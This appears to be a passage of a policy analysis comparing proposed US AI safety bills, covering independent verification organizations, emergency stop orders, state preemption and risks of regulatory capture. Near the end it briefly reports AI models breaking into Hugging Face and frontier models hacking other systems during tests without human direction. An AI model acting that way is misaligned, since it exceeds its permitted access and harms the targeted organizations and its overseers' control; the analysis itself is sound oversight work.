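To get a licence, an IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan that covers its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. The under secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. A licensed IVO has a right of access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the findings before the government sees them.

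The developer still chooses its IVO and presumably pays it. For the yearly audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. It leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the under secretary.

An IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This discourages careless approvals, but it also encourages an IVO to protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of, which may obscure the serious ones. An IVO has little else to lose, because the bill makes it immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct. Few firms would accept the work without some immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but this version protects negligent IVOs as fully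 as careful ones.

IVOs would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. Benefits are also easy to exaggerate before release, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a benchmark that lets observers see when a regulator has fallen short. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the developer makes this calculation first and decides whether to release the model.

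If the IVO finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The IVO gives an opinion on that reply within another week, and the developer must include the opinion in a follow-up report to the under secretary. A developer that misses these steps can be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill has no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice.

The bill also sets no date for licensing the first IVO, so an under secretary could postpone the whole system indefinitely by licensing nobody. Very large developers must retain an IVO within a year of the first licence. If the rules took six months and the first licence another six, developers would have until two years after enactment to retain one, and the first report could come six months later.

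ARI points out that the bill would override state safeguards immediately and permanently, while the market for private assessors would take years to develop. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names three state laws that this provision targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (whose new office opens in January), and Illinois's SB 315.

State attorneys general would get a smaller role in return. Those who opt in would receive incident and IVO reports and could sue developers under the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop and could resume only if a court dismissed the federal one. A lenient federal judgment could therefore prevent a state from pursuing stricter enforcement.

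### Emergency orders

The Commerce secretary holds the power to stop a model and must consult the under secretary, but can overrule the advice. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary must make a new finding every 90 days to renew it. Every order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and Congress must receive a copy within three days.

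These rules would have answered most of the questions that five senators asked after the government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. Any federal official, including the president, would also have to follow them to lawfully restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid them by giving a different reason, such as export control.

The bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension as short as the one in June could therefore begin and end before a judge considered it. The developer could get a hearing inside the Commerce Department, but the department would have 30 days to decide.

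The bill places fewer constraints on a secretary who prefers not to act. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary does not have to reply.

### Trahan's November revisions

On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions that would fix several of these weaknesses. An Office of AI Security, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, would take over, the government would assign evaluators to developers, and officials could issue corrective orders.

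An assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary, but Senate confirmation would remove the constitutional doubt and let senators question the nominee about ties to developers. Corrective orders would be a middle option between a recommendation that a developer can ignore and an emergency order that can be issued only when catastrophe is imminent. The government would assign evaluators much as pollution auditors were assigned in the Gujarat trial.

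Three other House members, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, have proposed a SAFE AI Act. It is only an outline, so it has no legal clauses to compare with those of a bill.

### Senator Warner's two boards

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two boards with similar names in separate bills. One bill, which a Republican objection blocked in the Senate on 29 September, would create an AI Safety Board. The other, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from July, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST.

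Five officials would each choose one or more members of the Risk Board: the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the heads of NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of whom would work for AI companies. The bill doesn't set the board's size or limit industry's share of its members. The list of qualifications is also badly drafted because, read literally, it requires each outside expert to be both affiliated and unaffiliated with an AI company.

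Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and elect their own chair. When an outside member left, the chair would nominate someone from a similar background and the board would vote on the nominee. After a few years, the board could have chosen many of its own members, including those from industry.

The board would recommend good practice on security and safety research, and design the tests that determine which capabilities pose a serious risk. It could not give developers orders, but the tests would give it power over them, because the bill's main duties apply only to models with such capabilities. Members would have to withdraw from votes that would "directly and materially" benefit them or their employers, but this rule might not cover a vote on a general definition that happened to exclude an employer's next model.

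The developer of a covered model would have to register it with NIST and give the NSA access to it, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before release. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could also try the model on copies of their systems before release, which might reveal dangers that a general test would miss. The June executive order calls for similar early government access but makes it voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act gives officials no right to test a model.

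After testing, the NSA could offer the developer only voluntary guidance, so a developer that complied and learned that its model could break into hospital networks could still release it on the 22nd day. A developer that withheld a model from testing would have a week after being notified to withdraw it and hand over access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. That minimum would be 1% of revenue for a model that earned $10 million a day.

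### The provisions side by side

In this table, "silent" means that the bill has no provision on the point, so general federal law applies.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Secure A.I. Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Commerce Department, with no office specified | Risk Board inside NIST; testing at the NSA |
| Leadership | One under secretary; the Commerce secretary controls emergency orders | Board of no fixed size, with an elected chair |
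| Appointment | By the Commerce secretary, without the Senate | By five officials; the Commerce secretary also picks outside experts |
| Removal | Silent | Required for breaking the conflict-of-interest policy or lacking a security clearance; otherwise silent |
| Funding | Fees for the register of developers; otherwise silent | Silent on the board |
| Hiring powers | Silent | Silent on the board |
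| Jobs after leaving | Silent | Silent on the board |
| Access | IVOs see records, staff and systems; officials see IVO reports and supporting material | The NSA gets the model and its weights 21 days before release |

General law is a poor substitute for specific rules on regulators' pay and later employment. It caps pay far below what developers offer, and it would let an official who had licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) or written the safety rules join a developer the next day.

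IVO staff are private employees, so the federal post-employment rules would not cover them. An evaluator could approve a developer's precautions and then go to work for that developer within days. Congress dealt with a similar problem in accounting after the Enron scandal. Since 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit as an employee of the firm during the previous year. The under secretary could write a similar condition into IVO licences, but a statutory rule would be harder for a later official to remove.

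### The likeliest failures and the cheapest repairs

If the July text of the FRONTIER Act fails, the most likely reason is that the under secretary's office has too little money and too few experts. Such an office would miss the 180-day deadline, license IVOs late or approve weak ones, and have to trust the IVOs' reports. The developers could then capture the office, because without its own testers it would depend on people they had hired.

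The obvious remedy is to restore the June draft's money and pay clauses. A cheaper amendment would leave state laws in force until a licensed IVO had completed its first assessment. This would cost the Treasury nothing and give developers, who want relief from state rules, a reason to lobby for a well-staffed federal office. Under the present text, they have a reason to prefer a slow office, because they get that relief on the first day and delays only postpone their obligations. With the amendment, states would have to keep enforcing their laws until the first assessment was complete, and developers would complain that they didn't know when federal law would take over.

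Trahan's revisions make political interference the greater danger. An office that can assign evaluators and order corrections is more useful to a White House that wants to help one company or punish another, and the president could dismiss the assistant secretary at any time. Congress could require the office to draw evaluators by lot from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and to publish the procedure. It could also require the office to give written reasons whenever it rejected an evaluator's finding, and neither amendment would need many staff.

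The same revisions would benefit from more repeat testing. The July bill already lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. If the law required this for a random fifth of assessments each year, with a different IVO each time, an evaluator could expect a second assessment even when the office's leaders preferred not to order one.

The greatest weakness of Warner's July bill is that the NSA could find a serious danger and offer confidential advice, and the developer could still release the model. The simplest amendment would require the NSA to send any such finding to the Commerce secretary and the congressional intelligence committees before the 21 days ended, and require the secretary to reply in writing. If Congress combined the two bills, the finding could also serve as evidence for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. Warner could reduce the risk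 of capture by barring board members who work for developers from voting on which capabilities the law covers.

Obernolte's earlier bill to establish CAISI in law fits badly with the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have Commerce set up the renamed center within 60 days, but would bar regulators from using what companies told the center (House Science Committee, 2026). If both bills passed, Commerce's regulator would have no experts of its own and could not get evidence from the center's experts. A short amendment could add an exception for imminent catastrophic risk. Companies might then tell the center a little less, but they would already have to report serious incidents to the under secretary.

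Anyone drafting a bill from the SAFE AI Act outline could avoid the main mistake of the July FRONTIER text by first writing the clauses on the office, its funding and its staff.

### Where the bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July. One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Subramanyam also sought to add language on containing models.

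Senators were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill. Their mid-September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

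Warner's AI Safety Board bill failed in the Senate on the same day. A single objection stops a bill when its sponsor asks to pass it by unanimous consent. The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, and Warner promised to keep pushing the AI bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will lapse. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules because frontier models had hacked other systems during tests without human direction. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans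 replied that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills, which gives them a chance to fill the gaps shown in the table. Trahan's November text now looks more likely than the July one to be the starting point. A bill that only Democrats supported would have little chance of becoming law, because it would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
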